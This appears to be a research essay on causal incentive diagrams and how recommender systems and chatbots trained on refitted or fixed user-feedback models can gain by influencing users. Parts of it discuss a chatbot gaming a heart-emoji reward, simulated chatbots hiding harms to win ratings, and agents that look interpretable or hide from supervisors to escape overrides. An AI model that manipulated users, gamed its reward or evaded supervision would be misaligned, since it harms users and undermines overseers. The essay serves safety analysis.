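Everitt and colleagues define a policy as responding to a variable X if there is a value x and a setting ε of the noise terms for which

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)

D(ε) is the action the policy produces with noise ε, and D_x(ε) is the action it would produce with the same noise if someone set X to x. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

In their post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who sees the weather forecast and whether his newspaper has come before deciding whether to water his lawn. His decision responds to the forecast, and also to a change in the weather itself, as long as the forecast reflects it. On a day when watering and not watering were equally good, he could base his decision on whether the newspaper had come without doing any worse. But another optimal policy ignores the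 newspaper, so the newspaper has no response incentive.

The post describes the change to X as a post-policy intervention. Mr Jones may act differently when the forecast changes, but he follows the same rule as before. Likewise, if one user of the recommender had started with a different opinion H, the estimate M would differ, and the recommender would apply its existing rule to the new estimate and perhaps pick other posts. Nobody would retrain the recommender or refit the click predictor.

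The graphical criterion, like the one for value of control, starts by deleting the arrows into the decision from observations that fail the test for value of information. The diagram admits a response incentive on X exactly when a directed path from X to the decision remains. If no path remains, some optimal policy ignores the deleted observations and uses only observations that don't depend on X, so D_x equals D for every value of the noise. If a path remains, one can choose the functions so that the path carries useful information and every optimal policy responds to X.

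Both designs of the recommender keep the path H → M → D, so the user's initial opinion can have a response incentive. But in design B that opinion has no value of information, because the recommender already sees the estimate. An optimal agent may therefore have to respond to a variable even if it would gain nothing by observing it.

### Counterfactual fairness

The same gap appears in work on fairness. A policy is *counterfactually fair* with respect to a sensitive attribute A, such as race, if

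Pr_π(D_a′ = d | pa, a) = Pr_π(D = d | pa, a)

for every decision d, every pair of values a and a′, and every set of observations pa that can occur together with a. To evaluate the left side, one starts from a person with attribute a and observations pa, infers what one can about the noise terms, and then sets the attribute to a′. This may change the observations, and the policy acts on the changed ones. The policy is fair if its decisions keep the same probabilities. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive.

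One example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this hypothetical group, race affects which school an applicant attended, the school affects the quality of the applicant's education, and gender has no effect on grades. A predictor could treat applicants differently by race or by gender, since both are upstream of its prediction. An accurate predictor can ignore gender, but it has to use the school, so race affects its prediction. There is therefore a response incentive on race but not on gender.

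If the university hides the school from the predictor, no optimal predictor has to respond to race. Race then gains value of information, because a predictor that could see it would use it to guess the school. When the predictor sees the school, race has no value of information, but it has a response incentive. An auditor who checked only for value of information would get the wrong answer about counterfactual fairness in both cases.

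Carey and colleagues give an example of a variable that matters but cannot have a response incentive. A driver's age affects the risk of an accident, but the model predicts accidents only from marital status and home address, neither of which depends on age in the example. Changing the driver's age would therefore not change any prediction.

All these tests change one person's attribute and keep the trained predictor fixed. They do not measure how the predictor would differ if the university had trained it on a different population.

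### Would a different mechanism lead to a different policy?

*Strategic relevance* concerns the choice of policy. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced it to determine when one decision rule matters for choosing another, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* extends it to the mechanisms of chance and utility variables. The mechanism of a variable X is strategically relevant to a decision if changing only that mechanism can make an optimal policy for the decision suboptimal.

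The graphical test is called *s-reachability*. The analyst adds the mechanism X̃ to the diagram as an extra cause of X. X is s-reachable if, given the action and the agent's observations, X̃ could still carry information about a utility that the decision affects. Kenton and colleagues prove that an arrow runs from X̃ to the policy D̃ exactly when X is s-reachable, assuming, among other things, that the agent acts optimally in every situation and always breaks ties the same way.

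Suppose an agent sees X, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and earns 1 if its action matches X. Every optimal policy copies X, so X has a response incentive. But because the agent sees X before acting, copying is still optimal if the probability that X is 1 changes to 0.99 or 0.01. The mechanism of X is therefore not strategically relevant.

This result depends on how we treat situations that never occur. If X is always 0, the policy "always 0" earns as much as copying X, but it stops being optimal once X is sometimes 1. Under the plain best-response standard, the distribution of X therefore matters. Strategic relevance excludes such cases, because one could have corrected the policy without any loss for the situations that never occurred. In the hiring problem, for instance, the proportion of hard-working people matters to the worker's policy under plain best responses but is not strategically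 relevant to it. The response incentive in the matching task also disappears if X is always 0, because "always 0" is then an optimal policy that does not respond to X.

The mouse on the ice is the opposite case. It observes nothing, so no arrow enters its decision and no variable can have a response incentive. Yet its best policy depends on the mechanisms of both its position and its utility. If its position matches its choice with probability p, and the cheese is on the right with probability q, going right succeeds with probability

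pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½)

With the original p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, going right succeeds with probability 0.7. If q falls to 0.1, that probability drops to 0.3 and the mouse should go left, although nothing upstream of its decision has changed. If q falls only to 0.6, going right still succeeds with probability 0.55, so the best policy stays the same. Strategic relevance requires only that some change in the mechanism would alter the best policy.

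The university's predictor provides a case of each kind. If schools differ in quality, changing an applicant's race can change the prediction. Changing the racial mix of applicants does not change the best predictor, because it already takes the school as an input. The quality of education has no response incentive because it is not upstream of the prediction, but if the better and worse schools swapped places, the university would need a different predictor.

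| Variable | Response incentive? | Mechanism strategically relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| X in the matching task | yes | no |
| An applicant's race | yes | no |
| The quality of an applicant's education | no | yes |
| Whether the mouse finds the cheese | no | yes |
| Mr Jones's weather forecast | yes | yes |
| Mr Jones's newspaper | no | no |

The forecast has both properties because Mr Jones acts on what it reports, and because he would use it differently if it became unreliable.

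Strategic relevance still holds the other mechanisms fixed, so it leaves out part of what happens in a learned system. In the one-step actor-critic system, the actor is trained to get a high prediction from the critic. If the effect of actions on the environment changes while the critic stays the same, the actor's best policy stays the same too. In practice the critic would learn the new effects, and the actor would then adapt to the new critic. Kenton and colleagues' mechanised diagram therefore has no arrow from the environment's mechanism to the actor's policy, only a path through the critic's mechanism.

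### Changing an action along one route

An action usually affects utility by several routes. In design A, where the reward is real clicks, the posts affect the reward directly, because people click on some kinds of post more than others, and also by changing the user's opinion. If we simply replace the posts, both effects change at once. To isolate the effect through opinion, we need the nested potential response U_{O_d}, which an analyst can compute in three steps:

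1. Fix all the noise terms. This settles who the user is and how they would react to anything.
2. Set the posts to d, and record the opinion that results. This is O_d.
3. Return to the original model with the same noise, in which the agent follows its own policy. Set the opinion to the recorded value and read off the reward.

With the click rates used earlier, "always polarising" is optimal in design A and earns 0.6. Let d be a calm feed, which polarises nobody. In the third step, ordinary users see polarising posts and click on them at a rate of 0.3. The expected value of U_{O_d} is therefore 0.3, compared with 0.6 for U.

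Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* on X, given that the agent has observed pa, by the condition that for every optimal policy π*

E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa]

Their formula does not specify how to choose d. In the earlier version, Carey and colleagues ask, for each optimal policy, whether the two sides differ for some possible situation and some alternative action d. Under either version, the recommender in design A has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

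Everitt and colleagues explain the condition by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other has all the remaining effects. X has an instrumental control incentive if the first copy affects utility. For the recommender, one copy would be the posts that shape the user's opinion and the other the posts the user gets to click on.

| Posts that shape the opinion | Posts the user can click on | Click rate |
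|---|---|---|
| Polarising | Polarising | 0.6 |
| Calm | Polarising | 0.3 |
| Polarising | Calm | 0.5 |
| Calm | Calm | 0.5 |

Changing the first copy from polarising to calm lowers the click rate by 0.3 if the second copy stays polarising, but has no effect if the second copy is calm. The analyst must therefore hold the second copy at what an optimal policy would choose. If polarised users clicked on polarising posts at a rate of 0.6 instead of 0.9, "always polarising" would earn 0.45, "always calm" would be optimal, and the instrumental control incentive would disappear, even though the diagram would still have all its arrows.

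Statisticians call the difference of −0.3 a *natural indirect effect*. It is indirect because it passes through an intermediate variable, and natural because that variable takes the value it would have had under the other action, not one the analyst picks. Changing only the second copy gives the natural direct effect, which is −0.1. The total effect of switching to calm posts is also −0.1. The direct and indirect effects do not add up to the total because a polarised opinion raises clicks only on polarising posts.

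### The criterion and what it includes

A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, U_{X_d} equals U, because either the decision cannot affect X, so X_d equals X, or X cannot affect utility. When there is such a path, Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which U_{X_d} and U differ.

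In the lecture example, class attendance and test results lie on such paths, but student illness does not. The utility node at the end of the path also counts, so both recommender designs admit an instrumental control incentive on clicks, with real clicks in one design and predicted clicks in the other. In design B, the user's opinion is not on any such path.

The condition requires only that the two sides differ, so it also covers effects that the agent would rather avoid. Suppose a courier earns 10 for a fast delivery that burns fuel worth 3, or 5 for a slow delivery that burns fuel worth 1. The fast delivery is optimal, with a utility of 7. If the courier drove fast but burned only as much fuel as on a slow trip, utility would be 9. The courier therefore has an instrumental control incentive on fuel consumption, even though burning fuel only lowers utility.

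The test for an instrumental control incentive uses an action-level intervention that can affect utility only through X. As section 2 explained, one can think of forcing an action as replacing the policy while preventing the change from reaching any other mechanism. The policy and all the other functions stay the same on both sides of the inequality. The formula does not allow the agent to gain new freedom and choose a new policy to exploit it, though the picture of two copies could suggest this.

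Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their post that keeping everyone else's policy fixed can be unrealistic. They count instrumental control incentives among the concepts that rely on hypothetical changes to the environment, and ask why policies would stay the same under such changes. They don't apply this concern to response incentives.

### An objection from correlated variables

Armstrong and Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives*, criticise how Carey and colleagues used the 2020 version of the concept, then called a control incentive. They object to the remedy behind design B, which scores a system on what people would have done if their opinions had not changed. In their example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players and makes money when players buy items. A new player who loses to a stronger opponent with an expensive item may conclude that the item made the difference,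 and buy it. To remove the incentive to cause such beliefs, the designers score the system on the purchases it predicts from the player's original ranking of the items.

This works if the choice of opponent affects only the ranking. Suppose a plain sword and a showy, more expensive one are equally good. The player learns to use a sword from either opponent, and a player with the original ranking would buy the plain one. The system then gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the showy sword.

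Suppose the expensive item is a mace. Facing an opponent with a mace makes the player think better of maces and also teaches the player to use one. The system needs a prediction for players who have learned to use a mace but still rank the two weapons equally, and its records contain no such players. The records are equally consistent with purchases depending on the ranking or on skill. If the predictor attributes purchases to skill, the remedy has no effect and the system keeps promoting the mace. Armstrong and Gorman add that the records may contain a few unusual cases, such as an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks, and the system's treatment of every player could then depend on that artist.

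If the sword costs 5 and the mace 20, and the predictor attributes purchases to skill, the optimal policy is to choose the opponent with the mace, and the predicted revenue is 20. Under the 2021 definition, there is no instrumental control incentive on the player's later ranking, because setting it to what it would have been after a match against the sword leaves the prediction at 20. There is one on the player's skill, because setting it to what it would have been after that match lowers the prediction to 5. Both results are correct for this predictor, but the system still changes the ranking, because every match that teaches the player to use a mace also changes what the player thinks of maces.

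The objection therefore leaves the definition and its graphical criterion intact, but it refutes the assumption that removing the incentive on one variable also removes the behaviour, since a correlated variable can produce the same behaviour. Carey and colleagues had already warned that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if variables act as proxies for one another. In reply to the post, the researchers who introduced the concept agreed that an agent may influence a variable as a side effect, and said they had added the word "instrumental" to clarify the distinction. The response to them was that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

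This problem does not depend on refitting. A predictor trained once and then frozen could make the same mistake, because the records it needs would be missing no matter which opponents the system had chosen.

### Intention and the comparison of policies

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose, roughly, that an agent intends to influence a variable if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that variable. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this idea to define which outcomes an agent intends. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he still would if the car were going to be destroyed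 anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

Formally, an agent that follows π intends certain outcomes if there is an alternative policy π̂ for which

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U with those outcomes as they would be under π]

The alternative must come from a *reference set* of policies that the agent could have followed instead. The outcomes may also need to be part of a larger set, because people can have several reasons that are sufficient only together, like a donor who wants to help, to look generous and to get a tax deduction. A minimality condition excludes anything not needed for the inequality to hold, such as the charity's newsletter.

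Under this definition, the courier does not intend to burn fuel. A slow trip that burned as much fuel as a fast one would have a utility of 5 − 3 = 2, which is less than the fast trip's 7. The courier does intend to arrive early, because a slow trip that still earned the fast-delivery payment would have a utility of 10 − 1 = 9, which is more than 7. Although intention and instrumental control incentives can differ in this way, Ward and colleagues prove that they have the same graphical criterion.

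The result of this test can depend on the reference set. Suppose that for the recommender in design A, the only alternative to "always polarising" is "always calm". Even if calm posts were guaranteed to produce the same opinions as polarising ones, they would earn only 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so by this test the recommender does not intend to polarise anyone. But suppose the first few posts settle the user's opinion and are too few to affect the overall click rate. We can then add a policy that opens with calm posts and shows polarising ones afterwards. It would normally earn 0.3, but with the opinions guaranteed it would earn 0.6. Adding this policy to the reference set means that the recommender does intend to polarise users, although its own policy and environment have not changed.

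Ward and colleagues also correct Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's stricter notion of intending to bring about an outcome, which requires that the outcome be the best one possible. In their example, a recommender's goal is to keep users watching, and a user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The recommender gets its highest reward when the user falls asleep, but it cannot cause this. Under the older definition, it intends the user to watch only in the cases where the user falls asleep, whereas under the newer one it intends this only where its choice of content makes the difference.

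These definitions compare whole policies, but they do not use policy-level interventions in the sense of section 2. Both sides of the inequality use the same functions for everything except the decision and the guaranteed outcomes. If the model contains a click predictor fitted to π, then π̂ is evaluated with the same predictor. The comparison therefore includes the direct term but not the refitting term.

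Ward and colleagues also define *behavioural intention*, which an observer can test without knowing the agent's utility function. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent adopts a different policy. If it does, the agent intended the outcome. This intervention is pre-policy for the agent, while the other functions again stay fixed. The two definitions agree if the agent would choose an optimal policy after every intervention and would switch policies only for a strict gain.

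Ward and colleagues' tests on the language model GPT-4, however, did not change any policy in the sense used here. When asked whether someone with a suspected heart attack should chew aspirin, GPT-4 urged the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to the user, and they treat its adjustment to the prompt as adaptation. But the model's weights stayed the same, so the experiment tests how a fixed policy responds to a new observation.

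Such an observation can change behaviour for other reasons. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Ward and colleagues note that their definition, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it. A simpler explanation is that the added sentence revealed what the text was about.

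In each definition in the table below, the fitted variables keep the functions they already had.

| Definition | What the analyst changes | What adapts | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Adds an arrow from X to the decision | The agent's policy | All functions other than the policy |
| Value of control | The function for X, which the agent may choose | The agent's policy | All other functions |
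| Response incentive | The value of X | Nothing | The optimal policy and all functions other than X's |
| Strategic relevance | The mechanism of X | The agent's policy | All other mechanisms |
| Instrumental control incentive | The action, but only in its effect through X | Nothing | The optimal policy, all functions and the action's other effects |
| Intention, comparing policies | The policy, with chosen outcomes kept as they were | Nothing | All other functions |
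| Behavioural intention | Guarantees chosen outcomes | The agent's policy | All other functions |

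## Can a diagram clear a system that does gain by influencing people?

Everitt and colleagues proposed design B to remove a recommender's incentive to manipulate users' opinions, and its diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on those opinions. But if engineers keep refitting the click predictor to the recommender's own logs, the recommender can get the most reward by polarising its users.

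Kenton and colleagues used design B to argue that analysts cannot always rely on such diagrams. Tom Everitt co-wrote both papers, so the second partly corrects his own earlier work.

### One diagram for two systems

The argument depends on how the engineers obtained the user model. If they trained it on past user data, as is common, the mechanised diagram contains the path Õ → Ũ → D̃, from how posts affect opinions, through the predictor, to the policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this path as goal-directed influence on the user, because the policy adapts to how posts change opinions.

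Now suppose the way the engineers built the predictor does not depend on how posts change opinions. The arrow from Õ to Ũ disappears, and so does the path. The ordinary diagram is the same in both cases, so an analyst with only that diagram cannot tell which system it describes.

The two systems can behave very differently. Let p be the probability that an all-polarising feed polarises a user. So far, p has been one half. A predictor fitted to data from the "always polarising" policy predicts a click rate of 0.3 + 0.6p for polarising posts. This exceeds the 0.5 for calm posts only if p is above one third, so "always polarising" is not stable if p is below that. A recommender whose predictor was fitted to data from people who had never used it would show calm posts whatever the value of p.

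Kenton and colleagues also explain why the ordinary diagram loses the arrow. They give one procedure for turning a mechanised diagram into an ordinary one and another for turning it back. The first procedure classifies a variable as a decision only if its mechanism stops adapting once the variable no longer affects anything. In design B, U's mechanism adapts even though U affects nothing in the diagram, so U does not count as a decision. The second procedure draws an arrow between two mechanisms only if it points to a decision's mechanism. Converting the mechanised diagram to an ordinary one and back therefore removes the arrow from Õ to Ũ.

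They conclude that analysts can trust graphical incentive analysis when, and only when, no mechanism other than a decision's has incoming arrows. They think this condition is often reasonable, since causal models commonly assume independent mechanisms, but they name sociological data and data generated by reinforcement learning agents during training as likely exceptions. The click logs of a deployed recommender arguably belong to both categories.

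"Only" is too strong if the question is whether a system gains by influencing people. Suppose a new recommender uses a predictor that engineers fitted to another platform's logs and then froze. The other platform showed nothing but polarising posts, so the predictor gives these posts a click rate of 0.6, and the new recommender does best by showing them too. The arrow from Õ to Ũ is present because the predictor would be different if the posts had not polarised the other platform's users. But the new recommender's policy does not affect the predictor, so the recommender would score 0.6 even if its own users were immune to the posts. The ordinary diagram therefore correctly shows that the recommender gains nothing by changing their opinions.

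A policy can gain through refitting only if there is also an arrow from D̃ to Ũ. The condition is therefore cautious. Meeting it rules out such a gain, but a diagram that fails it needs a closer look. The new platform's users still get a polarising feed, so the absence of a gain does not protect them.

### A predictor that leaves out influence

In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues had already called for a predictor that leaves out the effects of earlier posts. They suggested training it to predict how many clicks each post would receive if offered on its own. Kenton and colleagues accept that Everitt's group probably had such a predictor in mind.

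Offering posts individually is not enough if the users have already spent months with the recommender. After a long run of "always polarising", half of the users are polarised, and a single polarising post gets clicks at a rate of 0.6. The engineers would have to test the posts on people the recommender had not yet influenced, or correct for its influence. Farquhar and colleagues describe a general procedure for making that correction.

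They start by marking part of the environment as *delicate*, which means that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might qualify. The designers then train the agent on a *path-specific objective*, which leaves out any effect that an action has by way of the delicate state. This takes three steps:

1. Choose a default action or policy for comparison.
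2. Forecast how the delicate state would develop under that default.
3. Score each possible action in a model where the delicate state takes its forecast value and everything else responds to the action.

If Z is the delicate state, a the action and ā the default, the score is the utility of a with Z set to Z_ā, the value Z would take under ā. The test for an instrumental control incentive also uses a nested potential response, but designers use this score to train the agent rather than to analyse it.

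In one example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. An agent trained with the person's position fixed at "on the path" gains nothing by pushing, since the short way would still count as blocked, so it takes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, this agent takes the short way. It therefore responds to the person's position, which is the delicate state here, but does not use it as a means of getting more reward.

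Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to make the forecast. The most principled is to simulate a trusted policy. If that is too difficult, designers can use a rule for how the delicate state tends to develop, or keep the state fixed at its current or initial value. They classify design B, in which designers learn a model of a person's preferences and then freeze it, as a case of the last method.

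The choice of default matters. Suppose we reward a recommender for clicks but replace each user's later opinion with a forecast. All users start out unpolarised, and the click rates are the same as before.

| Source of the forecast opinions | Share of users counted as polarised | Click rate for polarising posts | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial opinions, kept fixed | 0 | 0.3 | Always calm |
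| A policy that picks posts at random | 1/4 | 0.45 | Always calm |
| "Always polarising" | 1/2 | 0.6 | Always polarising |
| The recommender's current policy, with a share r of polarising posts | r/2 | 0.3 + 0.3r | Always calm if r is below 2/3, always polarising if it is above |

In the first three rows, the recommender cannot gain by changing opinions. It still shows polarising posts in the third row, because the forecast describes people whom another policy has already polarised. The designers therefore have to choose a default policy they would be happy to see in use.

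The last row gives the same click rate as design B with a retrained predictor, so retraining the predictor on the recommender's logs amounts to using the current policy as the default. One user's posts cannot change the forecast for that user, but a change of policy can. Farquhar and colleagues require that the forecast not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, because the incentive would otherwise return. They also require that it not depend on the current policy, because standard proofs that training converges rely on this. In the recommender, the second requirement also removes the gain through refitting. Decoupled approval, an earlier method they discuss, meets only the first requirement, since it draws a separate sample from the agent's own policy.

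### What the procedure assumes

Designers need a causal graph that separates the delicate state from everything else. They must be able to observe that state at least partly, which is hard when the state is a person's beliefs. They also have to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. Finally, the delicate state must be robust to side effects. This may not hold for recommenders, because the posts that interest a user most might also radicalise them.

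Ordinary experiments also cannot measure the objective once effects extend over several steps. Suppose a post makes a user more active on the platform. Greater activity leads to more clicks, which should count toward the objective, but it also exposes the user to more opinions, which should not. Separating the two effects would require the same person to be both more active and no more active than before. A designer can do this in a simulation by rerunning the same person with the same noise and combining the results, but needs further assumptions when working with real people.

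Carey redraws design B to make the intended reading visible. The new diagram adds inert posts, the opinions the user would hold after seeing only those posts, and the clicks a user with those opinions would give the actual posts. These hypothetical clicks are the reward. Nobody can observe them, but Carey cites work by Micah Carroll and others, who infer them, under certain assumptions, from gradual shifts in how people behave over long sequences of posts.

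The redrawn diagram addresses the complaint about ambiguity, but it describes the ideal reward. A real system would use an estimate of the hypothetical clicks that engineers fit to data. If the assumptions behind the estimate are wrong, it can still depend on how the recommender influenced its users. Carey also notes that designers need either the agent's own causal model of the manipulation or data on how preferences develop naturally. But most advanced AI systems did not use explicit causal models when Carey wrote in 2024, and such user data can be expensive.

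### The indirect effect of a policy

The definition of an instrumental control incentive keeps the predictor fixed, so it cannot detect a gain through refitting. We can construct a counterpart that does. Keep the recommender's policy π as it is, but fit the predictor to the opinions that users would hold under another policy r:

1. Take the posts that π would show.
2. Build logs in which users respond to these posts with the opinions they would have under r.
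3. Fit the predictor to these logs, and calculate the reward of π with it.

If the reward differs from what π normally earns, π benefits or suffers from its own effect on opinions. Refitting can affect the reward for other reasons, so the second step changes only the opinions. In the cycle-lane example, a better-informed recommender gained from a refitted predictor even though no post changed anyone's opinion.

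In the running example, the predictor estimates a separate click rate for each kind of post, so the mix of posts in the logs makes no difference. The result of the three steps is therefore J(π; r), the reward of π with a predictor fitted to r. For a policy with a share q of polarising posts, the effect is

J(q; r) − J(q; q) = 0.3q(r − q)

The table applies this to the three stable policies.

| Policy in use | Reward with its own predictor | With opinions from "always calm" | With opinions from "always polarising" |
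|---|---|---|---|
| Always calm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two thirds polarising | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Always polarising | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

At the policy-level optimum, "always polarising", replacing the opinions with those of calm users lowers the reward from 0.6 to 0.3. The reward therefore depends on the route through opinion, and the loss is as large as in design A, where real clicks are the reward. At "always calm", the replacement changes nothing, because a recommender that shows no polarising posts does not use the predicted clicks on them.

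An instrumental control incentive requires the two sides to differ for every optimal policy, so whether one exists depends on which policies count as optimal. There is an incentive to influence opinions if only the policy-level optimum counts, but not if every stable policy counts, because the two sides are equal under "always calm". The assumptions of Kenton and colleagues fit the second choice better. Their agents choose the best policy given the other mechanisms, and the assumptions exclude agents that gain by changing those mechanisms through their own policy. The assumptions don't specify which agents learn to gain in this way.

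The result of their test for goal-directed influence also depends on which recommender it starts from. As section 2 showed, an "always polarising" recommender would become calm if posts stopped affecting opinions and the engineers refitted everything. An "always calm" recommender would not change, because a predictor fitted to its logs gives polarising posts a click rate of 0.3 regardless of how an all-polarising feed would affect people.

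Despite the zero in the first row, switching to polarising posts would still raise the calm recommender's reward once the engineers refitted the predictor. Evaluating the policy in use shows only whether a system already gains from changed opinions, so one also has to evaluate other policies to find out whether it could gain by changing them.

### Systems trained on users' reactions

A deployed chatbot comes close to design B. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to predict whether a user would respond to a chatbot's message with a heart emoji. The company fitted this reward model to a million examples from real conversations, then trained new versions of the chatbot to score well on it and on separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, heart reactions rose by 9.7 percent with a small weight on the new reward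 and by 28 percent with a larger one.

The more strongly optimised version also began to end conversations needlessly. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent in the baseline to 2.8 percent. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The reward model had learned this association, so the chatbot could earn the reward without changing anybody's opinion.

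The reward model depends on how people reacted to earlier versions of the chatbot, which fits Kenton and colleagues' reading. But Meta trained the new versions against a reward model that was already finished, as with the recommender that used another platform's logs. A loop would arise only if Meta refitted the reward model to conversations with the new chatbot and trained the chatbot again.

Han and colleagues also checked the reward model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot that Meta had not optimised for hearts. Its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the observed changes in heart reactions. This is some evidence that a predictor can remain useful when the policy changes. It is weaker evidence about versions trained to exploit the predictor, and a correlation would miss a shift in users that affected all versions equally. The tests measured reactions rather than opinions, so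 they cannot show whether the chatbot gained by changing what people think.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which a chatbot gained by influencing users. In each round, the researchers collected simulated users' ratings of the latest chatbot and trained it on them. In one setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave the chatbot's later messages higher ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the negative consequences, and users chose the harmful action much more often. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic, but it shows that a chatbot can learn through training to gain by influencing users when the setting makes that possible.

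This case fits design A, because the reward came from users whose choices the chatbot had already influenced. The users were language models that did not change between rounds. Freezing a model of a person therefore does not remove the incentive if the modelled person can be influenced. The incentive depends on whether the reward reflects that influence.

The same distinction applies to recent recommenders. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), a learned simulator uses the user's history to predict a rating from one to five for each candidate item. These ratings are the reward. The training algorithm treats the simulator as fixed, so the policy cannot gain by changing it during training. As in design B, whether the ratings include the effects of earlier recommendations depends on the data used to train the simulator.

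*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) uses a model that predicts a user's feedback on each recommendation from the earlier recommendations and the feedback on them. One of its methods generates several possible sequences of recommendations, adds up each sequence's predicted rewards with less weight on later ones, and shows the user the first item of the highest-scoring sequence. If some items make people respond more favourably to later ones, the model can learn this from its data, and sequences that begin with such items will score higher. The system could therefore gain by influencing users even if nobody refitted the model, and a diagram with a separate node for each recommendation would show the path.

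## Can the definitions be repaired for systems with fitted parts?

When engineers keep retraining the predictor in design B, the standard criteria miss an incentive to influence opinions. A repaired definition should detect that incentive and preserve the old definitions' correct results, such as whether a decision responds to something the agent sees. Four changes to the method could help, but each has a drawback.

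### Making the policy the decision

An analyst can let the decision node represent the choice of a whole policy, as Everitt and colleagues allow for Markov decision processes. Langlois and Everitt (2021) draw such diagrams in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, which studies agents whose actions may change before they take effect, for example because a supervisor overrides dangerous moves. An agent with policy π in state s performs action a with probability P_A(a | π, s). Without interference, this is the probability that π assigns to a. A safety constraint sets it to zero for forbidden actions and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

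Because P_A takes the whole policy as an input, it can describe a supervisor who adapts to the policy. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, a supervisor tries to interpret a neural network's hidden activations and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied. This supervisor would be a fitted variable in a diagram of single actions, but P_A represents the supervisor as a fixed function whose inputs include the policy.

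The click predictor can be drawn in the same way. Let Π be the recommender's policy, L the opinions of the users in the logs, and P the predictor that engineers fit to those logs. The diagram contains the path Π → L → P → U. It also has an arrow from Π to P, because the mix of posts in the logs can affect the predictor. Another path runs from Π to U through the posts shown. Functions depend on the policy only through ordinary arrows, so the old definitions apply as written.

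The logged opinions, L, lie on a directed path from the decision to utility, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on them. With the click rates from section 2, the incentive exists. The definition now covers the comparison directly, without the special construction needed in section 5.

The diagram assumes that the policy alone determines the predictor. If engineers fit the predictor to logs from several earlier policies, the diagram describes only the state that retraining would eventually reach. "Optimal" now refers to the policy-level optimum, so if retraining has settled on "always calm", the analysis describes a different recommender from the one in use.

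The larger drawback is that a diagram of policies cannot assign response incentives to events during an episode. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for working but loses 5 if it works through a stop signal. Every optimal policy obeys the signal, so in a diagram of single actions the signal has a response incentive. In a diagram of policies, the signal and the policy both point into the action, which is now a chance node. The signal is not upstream of the choice of policy, so it cannot have a response incentive. For the same reason, an applicant's race could not have one, and the link to counterfactual fairness would disappear. An analyst could still check whether the action changes with the signal under every optimal policy, but the graphical criterion covers only responses of the decision, which is now the choice of policy.

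Value of information also changes meaning. To let the recommender see each user's initial opinion, the analyst would have to enlarge the recommender's set of possible policies. An arrow from one user's opinion to Π would instead mean that the engineers learned this opinion before they trained the recommender.

Langlois and Everitt use response incentives to ask whether training would produce a different policy under a different supervisor. They draw P_A as a node with an arrow into the policy. A response incentive on P_A requires two paths from P_A to the same reward, one through the policy and one that avoids the policy. The agent gains by controlling the node where the paths meet. If they meet before the path through the policy reaches a state, the agent may gain from the form of its policy, for example by making its network look interpretable. The paper calls this an adversarial policy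 incentive. If the paths meet at a state or later, the agent may gain by steering towards states where the supervisor interferes less, perhaps by hiding, which the paper calls an adversarial state incentive. Whether an algorithm has either incentive depends on the objective it optimises. One objective in the paper is not a well-defined optimisation problem, so no single-decision diagram can represent it.

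Kenton and colleagues object to the arrow from P_A to the policy, because an arrow into a decision normally represents an observation. Langlois and Everitt use the arrow to mean only that the learning algorithm yields different policies for different supervisors, and they note that the algorithm need not observe P_A directly. Kenton and colleagues redraw the example so that each decision observes only the current state and a separate node represents the action after any override. The mechanised diagram then has an arrow from that node's mechanism to the policy. This distinguishes a robot that sees a stop signal from one that has merely trained under a supervisor who sometimes stops it.

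### Treating the fitted part as another agent

The predictor has its own objective, accuracy, so an analyst can draw it as a second agent. Kenton and colleagues test this approach on the one-step actor-critic system. The actor's action A leads to a state S, which determines the reward R. The critic's decision is Q, its list of predicted rewards. The actor's utility is Y, the prediction for the action taken, and the critic's is W = −(R − Y)².

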